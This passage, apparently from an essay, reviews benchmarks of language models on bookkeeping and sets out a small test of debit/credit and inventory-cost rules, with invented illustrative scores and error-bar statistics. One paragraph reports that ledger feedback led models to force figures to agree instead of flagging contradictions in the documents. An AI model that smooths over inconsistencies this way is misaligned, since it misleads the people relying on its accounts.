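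For each transaction, the models received the date, value and direction, the names and owners of the wallets, and the history of similar receipts. They also received the organisation's full list of accounts, typically 569 of them. Each model made three attempts at each entry. The figures below are averages across the 12 models. They come from the attempt with the highest overall score, so they probably overstate how well a single attempt would do.

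| Part of the entry | Agreement with the organisation's entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity of the crypto-asset | 100.0% |
| Debit or credit side | 98.1% |
| Amount | 97.8% |
| Deciding account | 56.3% |

The deciding account is the one that takes the most accounting judgement to choose. For example, when a company receives digital dollars in one of its wallets, the account to debit is easy to identify because it is the wallet's own. The deciding account is the one to credit, which could be a customer's unpaid bill, a loan, or the gains of a particular trading strategy.

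The high score for debits and credits is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has learned a general rule. The 118 entries contain only 246 lines, so at least 108 entries consist of one debit and one credit. The score also doesn't measure whether the accounts are right. A model can get the debit and credit right by debiting the wallet when assets come in, crediting it when they go out, and putting any account on the other line. This is the same surface pattern that links "cash" with a credit in the van purchase, except that here the input states the direction. The input also contains the transaction's value, so for most entries the model only has to copy the amount.

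The low score for deciding which account to use also isn't good evidence that the models don't know general accounting rules. Textbooks explain that an increase in an asset is a debit, but only a company's own records show which account it uses for gains from a particular trading strategy. A model can't learn that convention from public training text, so it has to infer it from wallet names, owners and past transactions.

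The errors fit this explanation. The models chose the wrong deciding account in 1,997 of 4,248 attempts but got the accounting treatment wrong in only 1,073, so in at least 924 attempts they chose the wrong account despite getting the treatment right. Khattab and colleagues report that models often chose a generic account where the organisation had a more specific one. Scores were highest for fees (87.5 percent), where the transaction itself largely determines the account, and lowest for income and expenses (67.5 percent).

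Of the 1,073 wrong treatments, 454 involved transactions between companies in the same group, which require more than choosing between similar accounts. The model has to notice that the two wallets belong to different companies, then work out which one owes the other. A model that had learned the general rule would still get the entry wrong if it missed the change of owner.

The answer key contains what each organisation posted, which may not be the only correct treatment. Khattab and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research showing that American public companies accounted for crypto-assets in widely different ways between 2013 and 2022. An unknown share of the accounts marked wrong may therefore be defensible, or better than the original. Accountants could help measure that share by reviewing a sample of the disagreements without knowing which entry came from the company.

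Partial credit makes the overall scores hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced every amount in their correct entries with 999.99, most of these wrong entries still scored 85 or 90 percent. So Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the best average score in the benchmark at 77.4 percent, could have produced many entries that a company couldn't use. Kimi K3 did best on a stricter measure, producing at least one fully acceptable entry in three attempts for 56.8 percent of transactions.

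*Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, from another vendor, Digits, describes a test on 2,000 transactions from four businesses, with answers from an independent panel of accountants. Using a panel avoids treating one bookkeeper's choice as the correct answer, but the panel may not know a company's own conventions. Digits also included its own product in the comparison.

### From documents to a balance sheet

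A ledger entry is only one step in preparing accounts. In *FinBalance* (June 2026), Tumpati, Agarwal and other university researchers tested whether language models could turn source documents into a finished balance sheet. They wrote a program that generates invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents for invented businesses, then calculates the correct entries from accounting policies that people specified. Because the documents are new, a model can't just remember the answers, though it could still rely on patterns from similar exercises.

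The main test has 710 sets of documents. For 480 of them, the model must write the journal entries, cite the supporting documents and report the closing balance sheet. The other 230 contain a contradiction, such as an expired tax exemption certificate that a company still uses, and the model must identify the problem instead of producing accounts.

Tumpati and colleagues checked the balance sheet the model reported, then entered the model's journal entries into a ledger program and checked the balance sheet it produced. The table shows how often each balance sheet was exactly right.

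| Model | Version | Reported balance sheet | Balance sheet from its entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | Not stated | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | July 2025 | 1.3% | 30.2% |

In four of the six models, the entries were right much more often than the reported totals. For example, a model might report current assets of 48,500 when its own entries add up to 51,300. Not knowing an accounting rule can't explain this error, because the model has already applied the rules in its entries and only has to combine the results.

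GPT-5 had no such gap, but it was the only model the researchers ran with reasoning turned on, at a low setting. The others had to produce a long set of entries and a final balance sheet without working through the totals first, so the gap may reflect the settings as much as the models. Grok 4.3 had a small gap because it wrote only 40 percent as many entries as it should have, and its totals matched that incomplete set of books.

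The researchers then let three of the models with a large gap revise their answers. The ledger program compared each model's reported balance sheet with the one implied by its entries and returned the differences, but not the correct figures. After one revision, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. Of 45 cases where Gemini's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong, this feedback fixed 84 percent. Generating three new answers and choosing the best with the ledger's help fixed only 29 percent.

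The feedback reduced the share of contradictions in the documents that the models identified correctly, by 17 percentage points for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. Gemini's share fell by 13 points, which could be due to chance. A list of differences probably makes a model more likely to force the figures to agree, even when it should report that they can't. Without feedback, the six models detected a problem in 80 percent of the contradictory sets and identified it exactly in 72 percent.

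Tumpati and colleagues also counted Gemini's errors by type across the 480 sets without contradictions.

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right accounts and amount, wrong supporting documents | 3,890 |
| Missing entry | 1,033 |
| Extra entry | 584 |
| Wrong amount | 202 |
| Wrong account | 85 |

Citing the wrong documents was by far the most common mistake. In a smaller set of cases, stronger instructions about citations lowered the rate of this mistake by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. Gemini had trouble distinguishing similar documents, which is a serious fault for an auditor but has little to do with knowing debits and credits.

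The software undercounts wrong accounts because it uses that label only when the documents and the amount are right. It counts an entry with both the wrong account and the wrong documents as one missing and one extra entry. But even if every extra entry had a wrong account, the total would be 669, far below the number of citation errors. Unlike the models in the crypto test, Gemini had a fixed list of permitted accounts and no private company conventions to follow. This makes it more plausible that company-specific choices, rather than the general rules, caused most of the trouble with choosing accounts.

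Gemini did much worse on some topics than on others. Its entries produced the right balance sheet in only 21 percent of the sets that involved leases and 8 percent of those that involved foreign currency. However, these topics appear mostly in the harder sets, which have more documents and more steps. Giving Gemini one lease and asking for one entry would be a better test of whether it has learned the lease rules.

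### Checking accounts against a stated rule

*FinRule-Bench* puts the accounting rules in the prompt, so a model can't fail simply because it never learned them. The researchers took real financial statements from American companies' 2024 annual reports, inserted errors, and tested four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. The benchmark has 16 rules, with three or five for each type of statement. GPT-4o did best on every task.

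| Task | GPT-4o without examples | GPT-4o's best score with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a statement follows one rule | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| Identify the one violated rule | 59.2% | 68.9% |
| Detect whether a statement violates any rule | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| List every violated rule | 23.4% | 34.2% |

The researchers conclude that models handle single rules well but struggle to tell rules apart and to find several violations. Their conclusion about single rules is generous, because random answers to a yes-or-no question would score 50 percent if half the statements followed the rule. Random choices among three or five rules would score only 33 or 20 percent. Relative to guessing, GPT-4o identified the violated rule at least as well as it checked a single rule.

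The low score for listing every violation could also result from occasional errors on individual rules. An exact list for an income statement requires five correct judgements, one per rule. If a model judges each rule correctly 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 33 percent of the time. The low score matters to anyone who wants a complete audit, but it doesn't show that the model reasons worse when a statement has several problems.

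In the single-rule task, giving the model examples raised accuracy on rules that apply only under certain conditions from 60 to 98 percent, but lowered accuracy on arithmetic rules from 92 to 66 percent. The rules were the same with and without examples, so part of each score reflects how the model interpreted the task. Because the prompt supplied the rules, success doesn't show that the model already knew them.

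*AuditBench*, from 2025, requires more recall because models have to find errors in financial statements and connect them to the accounting standards they violate. The models had difficulty explaining the errors and citing the relevant standards. This could be because they lacked facts about the standards, even when they detected that the figures were wrong.

### When mistakes carry over

Accountants close the books every month, and each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. Penrose, a New York company, tested language models on this work in 2025 with AccountingBench, which uses a year of financial data from a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models usually came within 1 percent of a human accountant's balances after the first month but became less accurate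 as the year went on.

If a model fails to record a monthly subscription payment of 500 in January, the cash balance in the ledger will be 500 too high until someone corrects it. If the model makes the same mistake every month, the error reaches 6,000 by December.

The debit rule is the same in December as in January, so a decline in accuracy over the year is poor evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. The decline shows that the model doesn't reliably find and fix earlier mistakes. The models in the Penrose test are old, so their results are weak evidence of how far current models would drift.

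Benchek and colleagues tested newer models on single month-end tasks in July 2026. Their benchmark comes from Mercor, which sells AI training data, and Ramp, a financial software company. It has 160 tasks set at ten invented companies, and a model typically has to find and read about seven files to complete one. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the grading criteria. Given eight attempts at each task, no model completed more than 21.5 percent of the tasks perfectly at least once, and none completed more than 2.6 percent perfectly every time. These figures understate general ability, because the developers chose tasks that three earlier models had done badly on.

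In one example task, a law firm had recorded 23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an expense. It should have recorded them as an asset, because they were costs it had advanced for a client. Muse Spark 1.1 found the bills but didn't open the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees. It concluded that no adjustment was necessary because the account for client advances was zero in both sets of records. The two balances matched because both left out the fees.

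Benchek and colleagues had an AI model classify 74 failures by the three best models. It labelled about 72 percent of them as reasoning errors and none as errors in using software. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied them on the wrong basis. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a report from a programme director as a donor's written permission to release 15,000 in restricted funds. The label "reasoning error" doesn't show whether the model hadn't learned that such funds require the donor's permission, or had learned the rule and misapplied it.

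### The newest vendor scores

Scores have continued to rise. The best score on the current leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5 percent of criteria, up from 56.4 percent. Part of the increase may come from a change in the benchmark, which now has 100 tasks instead of 160.

The best models already do better than many accountants on simpler work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of its month-end tasks. They averaged about 37 percent, with scores from 0 to about 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69 percent. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants*, the test had only four tasks, which involved finding details in documents, doing calculations and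 putting the results in a table.

The accountants were all licensed and had an average of 5.5 years' experience, so they certainly knew how to record an asset. Their low scores must have come mostly from other problems, such as overlooking a document or misreading an instruction. A model's score of 37 percent on such a task may likewise reflect problems other than not knowing the rules. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, and the small number of tasks adds further uncertainty.

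DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 42 models on 101 tasks, including classifying transactions, writing journal entries and reconciling bank accounts. In *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, Abaza (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.5 scored highest, at 84.2 percent, followed by GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 at 83.2 percent each. With only 101 tasks, a one-point gap between the leaders means little. The overall score also combines eight kinds of work, and a mistake in any of them could have several causes.

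Claude Opus 5 took three of these vendor tests, scoring 100 percent on Mercor's simplified tasks and 72.3 percent on DualEntry's test. In the crypto test, it produced at least one fully acceptable entry in three attempts for only 45.8 percent of transactions. Its knowledge of accounting was the same in all three tests, but the crypto entries depended heavily on the habits of particular companies, while Mercor's simplified tasks came with clear instructions.

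### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

The same wrong figure in a set of accounts can have different causes. Suppose a company pays 12,000 on 1 October for a year of insurance, and its financial year ends on 31 December. It should record three months' cost, 3,000, as an expense and the remaining 9,000 as an asset, because it has paid for insurance it hasn't used yet. A tester can narrow down the cause of a mistake by giving the model one kind of help at a time.

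| Cause | Example of the mistake | Help that should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Records all 12,000 as an expense this year | The rule for costs paid in advance |
| Unfamiliar company convention | Uses a general account for prepaid costs when the company has one for vehicle insurance | The company's earlier entries |
| Arithmetic | Calculates three months' cost as 4,000 | A calculator |
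| Document handling | Uses last year's invoice for 10,800 and records an expense of 2,700 | Only the relevant invoice |
| Bookkeeping | Writes the correct entry but leaves it out of the balance sheet | Software that adds up the entries |

The published tests provide direct evidence for some of these causes. Calculators and other tools raised GPT-4's exam scores, removing irrelevant documents reduced Gemini's citation errors, and ledger feedback corrected many balance sheets. The evidence that missing rules cause errors is weaker. In *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute more than half of the errors in their accounting tests to misunderstood principles or gaps in knowledge. However, they put their accounting questions only to GPT-4, from 2023, and GLM-4, from 2024, and they give little detail about how they classified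 the errors. In the 2026 crypto test, models got the accounting treatment wrong in about a quarter of attempts, so a missing general rule could have caused a wrong treatment in roughly a quarter of attempts at most.

When a model corrects a mistake after being given the rule, it may have already learned the rule but not applied it, as the Chinese court cases showed. The tester should therefore ask about the rule separately before providing it.

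## A worked test of two accounting rules

Anyone with access to a chatbot can run a small test like the one below. It covers which side of an account an entry goes on, and how much cost a company records when it sells goods from inventory. The tester can type the questions into a chat window or have a program send them automatically through an API. The scores in this section are invented for illustration.

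The tester starts a new conversation for every question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and turns off web search and memory of past chats. The model version and reasoning setting should stay the same throughout.

### One deposit in two sets of books

Northgate Ltd pays 500 in cash into its account at Eastbrook Bank. Both businesses record the event.

| Books | Debit | Credit |
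|---|---|---|
| Northgate's | Bank account (asset) 500 | Cash (asset) 500 |
| Eastbrook's | Cash (asset) 500 | Northgate's deposit (liability) 500 |

Northgate has exchanged cash for a claim on the bank. Eastbrook has received the cash but owes Northgate the same amount. The tester asks, "In Northgate's books, is the entry to the account 'Eastbrook Bank' a debit or a credit?" In a separate conversation, the tester asks the same about the account "Northgate deposit" in Eastbrook's books. The correct answer is debit for the first question and credit for the second.

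Everyday banking language fits only the bank's books. In *The Double-Entry Counting Method*, Blais (2016) points out that "credit" on a bank statement means money paid in and "debit" means money taken out. Prakash (2022) explains in *Correction to doc on double-entry* that banks write statements from their own point of view, and a deposit increases what the bank owes. According to AccountingCoach, the name "debit card" probably also comes from the bank's point of view, because a card payment reduces the bank's liability to the customer. A model that has learned "deposit means credit" from such text gets Eastbrook's books right and Northgate's wrong, so it would score 100 percent on a test that covered only the bank's books.

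A model that has memorised the usual textbook entry, in which a company debits its bank account, makes the opposite mistake. So does a model that always answers "debit", so the test also needs withdrawals to tell the two apart. When Northgate takes out 200, the correct answers are credit in its own books and debit in Eastbrook's. Each of the three shortcuts gets a different two of the four questions right. A model that guesses gets all four right one time in 16.

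Even specialists mix up "debit" and "credit". The guide by Blais, who wrote the accounting program Beancount, had them reversed until a user, Prakash, pointed it out. Figueroa and colleagues, who tested small models on Beancount entries, also reverse them when they describe a cash withdrawal on a credit card as a debit to the liability and a credit to cash. The tester should therefore work out the answers from the account types instead of copying them from a web page.

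### New names and swapped words

The next version leaves the words "bank" and "deposit" out of the question, so the usual cue is missing. A market trader leaves 500 in notes with a firm called Tallow & Finch, which must return the money whenever the trader asks. The trader debits "Held by Tallow & Finch", and the firm credits "Owed to trader".

A model that has learned the debit rule could still fail here if it doesn't identify the amount as money the firm owes. The tester can check this by asking separately whether the amount is an asset or a liability in the firm's books.

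Another version uses Northgate and Eastbrook again but states a different convention: "In this exercise, an increase in an asset is a credit and an increase in a liability is a debit. Decreases go on the opposite sides." Northgate now credits its bank account and Eastbrook debits the liability. A model that relies on the cue "deposit means credit" gets Northgate right and Eastbrook wrong, the reverse of before. A model that keeps to the usual convention gets both wrong. As a control, the tester should also state the usual convention in the same format.

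### Three costs for the same goods

A shop buys 100 lamps at 10 each, then another 100 at 14, and sells 120 of them. The shop has spent 2,400 on lamps, and an accounting method determines how much of that counts as the cost of the lamps sold.

| Method | Cost of sales | Remaining inventory |
|---|---|---|
| First-in first-out | 100 × 10 + 20 × 14 = 1,280 | 80 × 14 = 1,120 |
| Last-in first-out | 100 × 14 + 20 × 10 = 1,600 | 80 × 10 = 800 |
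| Weighted average | 120 × 12 = 1,440 | 80 × 12 = 960 |

If the question doesn't name a method, the answer shows which one the model uses by default. A wrong answer to a question that does name a method often shows what went wrong. For example, if the tester asks for the cost of sales under first-in first-out, a model that answers 1,600 has used last-in first-out, and one that answers 1,440 has used the average. An answer of 1,120 is the remaining inventory under first-in first-out, while 1,200 comes from pricing every lamp at 10 and 1,680 from pricing every lamp at 14.

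This works only if different mistakes give different numbers. Because the two purchases above are the same size, the weighted average and the simple average of the two prices are both 12. If the shop instead buys 60 lamps at 10 and 140 at 14, then sells 150, the weighted average gives a cost of 1,920 and the simple average gives 1,800. Both purchases should also come before the sale. If the shop in the original example sells 60 lamps before the second purchase and 60 after it, applying last-in first-out at each sale gives 60 × 10 + 60 × 14 = 1,440, the same as the average over the whole period.

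Textbook examples often use rising prices, so a model may have learned that first-in first-out means using the cheaper goods first. Reversing the prices tests this. If the first 100 lamps cost 14 each and the next 100 cost 10 each, the cost of 120 lamps sold is 1,600 under first-in first-out and 1,280 under last-in first-out.

A further test can use highest-cost-first, a less familiar method that comes from tax software for shares and crypto-assets. It appears in *Lot tracking*, part of the documentation for hledger, another accounting program. Suppose the shop buys 100 lamps at 10, 100 at 14 and 100 at 12, then sells 120. Highest-cost-first gives 100 × 14 + 20 × 12 = 1,640, while last-in first-out gives 1,480, first-in first-out 1,280 and the average 1,440. The question should explain the method, so it mainly tests whether the model can follow a stated rule rather than recall one it has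 stored.

IFRS forbids last-in first-out, although US GAAP allows it. The international standard-setter permitted it as an alternative until December 2003. IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 2 Inventories* (2003) explains that the method generally misrepresents how goods move and leaves inventory on the balance sheet at amounts unrelated to recent costs. In the example, the method values the remaining lamps at 10 each, although the latest ones cost 14. IFRS Foundation's *IAS 2 Inventories* (2026) lists only first-in first-out and weighted average for interchangeable goods.

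The tester should ask, in a separate question from the calculation, which methods IFRS permits, for example by asking which of 1,280, 1,440 and 1,600 an IFRS company may report. If the tester asked for an IFRS company's cost under last-in first-out, a model could be right either to answer 1,600 or to object that IFRS prohibits the method.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, the remembered examples are the textbook entry for a company's deposit and the answer 1,280 for first-in first-out. The surface patterns are "deposit means credit" and "first-in first-out means the cheaper goods".

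| Question | Correct answer | Remembered example | Surface pattern | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, customer's books | Debit | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Deposit, bank's books | Credit | Wrong | Right | Right |
| New names, either set of books | Depends on the books | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Right |
| Words swapped, customer's books | Credit | Wrong | Right | Right, unless the model reverts to the usual convention |
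| Words swapped, bank's books | Debit | Right | Wrong | Right, unless the model reverts to the usual convention |
| First-in first-out, original numbers | 1,280 | Right | Right | Right |
| First-in first-out, new numbers, rising prices | Varies | Wrong | Right | Right |
| First-in first-out, original numbers with prices reversed | 1,600 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Highest-cost-first, three purchases | 1,640 | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Right |

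The remembered entry and the deposit cue each score 50 percent across the four deposit rows, so the average doesn't show which one a model used. The tester should report each row separately and also count how often the model gets both sets of books right for the same transaction, which neither shortcut ever does.

### Answers that software can check

Asking for a complete entry is more demanding than asking for one word, but people can write the same entry in many ways. Plain-text accounting programs such as Beancount and hledger solve much of this problem with a fixed format. As hledger's *Accounting basics* explains, positive numbers are debits, negative numbers are credits, and the amounts in each transaction must add up to zero. Eastbrook's entry looks like this in Beancount:

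```
2026-12-01 * "Northgate pays in cash"
  Assets:Cash                       500 USD
  Liabilities:Deposits:Northgate   -500 USD
```

The software checks that each entry balances and rejects any that uses an account missing from the books. A short program then compares the accounts and amounts with the answer key. Tumpati and colleagues gave full credit only if the debit account, the credit account, the amount to the nearest cent and the supporting documents all matched. A model might correctly split the 500 into two lines of 250, which wouldn't match the key line by line. Adding up the change in each account before the comparison avoids this problem.

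Using another language model as the marker is riskier than using a computed answer key. When Figueroa and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten nonsensical accounting scenarios, it failed to spot the problem in any of them. GPT-4o is an old model, but with a computed key there is no need to establish how good the marker is. The few fully correct answers in their study also closely resembled the examples in the prompt. An example that shows the format, such as a payment of wages, should therefore be unrelated to the test.

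Questions that use plus and minus signs don't test whether a model understands the words "debit" and "credit", so the tester should ask some questions in each form. The prompt also has to state what the signs mean. Reversing the usual signs in a test isn't entirely artificial, because some real systems make credits positive. Prakash mentions an accounting program called pta that does this. The fifth edition of the International Monetary Fund's manual on the balance of payments did too, so an increase in assets had a minus sign.

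Beancount can also calculate the inventory answers. By default, it reports an error if a sale could come from more than one purchase, as Blais (2016), in *How Inventories Work*, explains. If the user selects first-in first-out or last-in first-out, it chooses the units automatically. Blais wrote that it did not yet support averages, and hledger's comparison from September 2026 still doesn't list them among its methods. Version 2 of hledger, which is available as a preview, does support averages. It updates the average cost after each purchase:

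new average = (old quantity × old average + new quantity × new price) / total quantity

The model itself has to give the cost. If it only records the sale of 120 lamps and the software chooses which ones, a correct cost is no evidence that the model has learned the method.

### How many questions the test needs

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent right-or-wrong questions as

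standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90 percent on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about ±4 points, so the model's true rate is probably between 86 and 94 percent.

Two hundred questions from one template are not independent. If the tester changes only the company names and amounts in the Northgate question, a model that misreads the template may get all 200 wrong for the same reason. Rewordings of one case have the same problem. If every case has *m* versions, and results within a case have a correlation of *r*, Miller's correction multiplies the margin by

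√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 40 cases, five versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows from ±4 to ±7 points. If the model always gets all five versions of a case right or all five wrong, the 200 answers give no more information than 40 would, and the margin is ±9. Miller found that correcting for this correlation roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10 percent on another reading test.

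Software can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of the results. It should draw whole cases, with all their versions, as the program *evalci* (2026) does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for paraphrases and cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

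Rewordings are still useful for measuring consistency. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of cases right under each of five wordings. If its errors are independent, it gets all five versions of a case right only

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent of the time. If it always fails on the same cases, the figure is 90 percent. A result near 59 percent suggests occasional slips, while one near 90 percent suggests a problem with particular cases, such as an account that the model always misclassifies.

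Asking the same question several times also reduces noise, as long as the tester averages the answers to each question before calculating the margin. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and Miller advises against setting it to zero just to remove noise. A model that gives the right one-word answer 60 percent of the time at its normal setting could then appear to be always right.

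To compare two versions of a question, the tester should match them case by case. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 ordinary cases right and 168 of their variants, a drop of 6 points. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the margin on the drop is ±6.6 points, so it could be due to chance. But suppose the model got 14 cases right only in the ordinary version and 2 right only in the variant. The other 184 pairs had the same result both times, which makes the difference much more precise:

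standard error = √((16/200 − 0.06²) / 200) ≈ 0.0195

The margin is now ±3.8 points, so the drop is probably real. If the pairs varied as much as they did here, the tester would need about 170 independent pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop this large. Detecting the larger differences in the prediction table would take far fewer. A model that follows the deposit cue should get almost no answers right for the customer's books, while one that follows the general rule should get almost all of them right, so ten independent cases would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

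Comparing many kinds of question also makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester makes nine independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this.

### Two invented results

Suppose a tester writes 50 independent cases for each row below and gives them to two models. A model that guesses would score 25 percent on any row that requires both sets of books.

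| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits and withdrawals, bank's books | 96% | 98% |
| The same cases, customer's books | 94% | 66% |
| Both sets of books right | 92% | 64% |
| New names, both right | 90% | 32% |
| Words swapped, both right | 62% | 14% |
| First-in first-out, rising prices | 98% | 96% |
| First-in first-out, falling prices | 94% | 30% |
| Highest-cost-first | 90% | 34% |

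On a test with only the bank's books and rising prices, both models would average 97 percent. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about ±8 points at 90 percent and ±14 at 60 percent, so the small differences in those rows could be due to chance, but the differences in the other rows are too large for that.

Model B's errors fit the surface patterns. Suppose 31 of its 35 wrong answers on falling prices equal the cost of using the cheaper lamps first. Model B can't simply have confused the names of the methods, because it gets first-in first-out right when prices rise. On deposits, its score of 66 percent for the customer's books is too high for a model that always follows the bank-statement cue. It may also have memorised the usual company entry, which would explain why its score falls to about chance when the names are new.

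Model A does about as well on new names and falling prices as on the familiar questions, as expected if it learned the general rule. It does poorly on the swapped words. Suppose it gives the usual answer for both sets of books in 16 of its 19 failures there, and scores 94 percent when the prompt states the usual convention in the same format. Then it is probably reverting to what it learned in training. This wouldn't matter much to a company that uses the usual convention.

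Asking more questions could clarify some of Model B's errors. Model B might correctly answer that Northgate's bank balance is an asset and that an increase in an asset is a debit, yet still credit the account because it fails to combine the two. These answers alone couldn't show whether the deposit cue had overridden a working rule or whether the model had only memorised the rule as a sentence.

Model A's high scores also have more than one possible explanation. Many websites explain why banks use "debit" and "credit" the other way round from their customers, so the model may have memorised that explanation. Money left with Tallow & Finch also resembles a bank deposit, so a model with enough stored examples could answer by analogy. Only someone with the training text could check how closely its examples resemble the test questions. A researcher with the weights could change the part of the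 model's internal activity that represents the account type and see whether the entry changes sides.

A chat service may also give the model tools that the tester can't see. If Model A runs a program to calculate the cost of the lamps, a right answer still shows that it chose the correct quantities and prices, but not that the network did the arithmetic. An API usually gives the tester more control over the model's tools than a chat service does.
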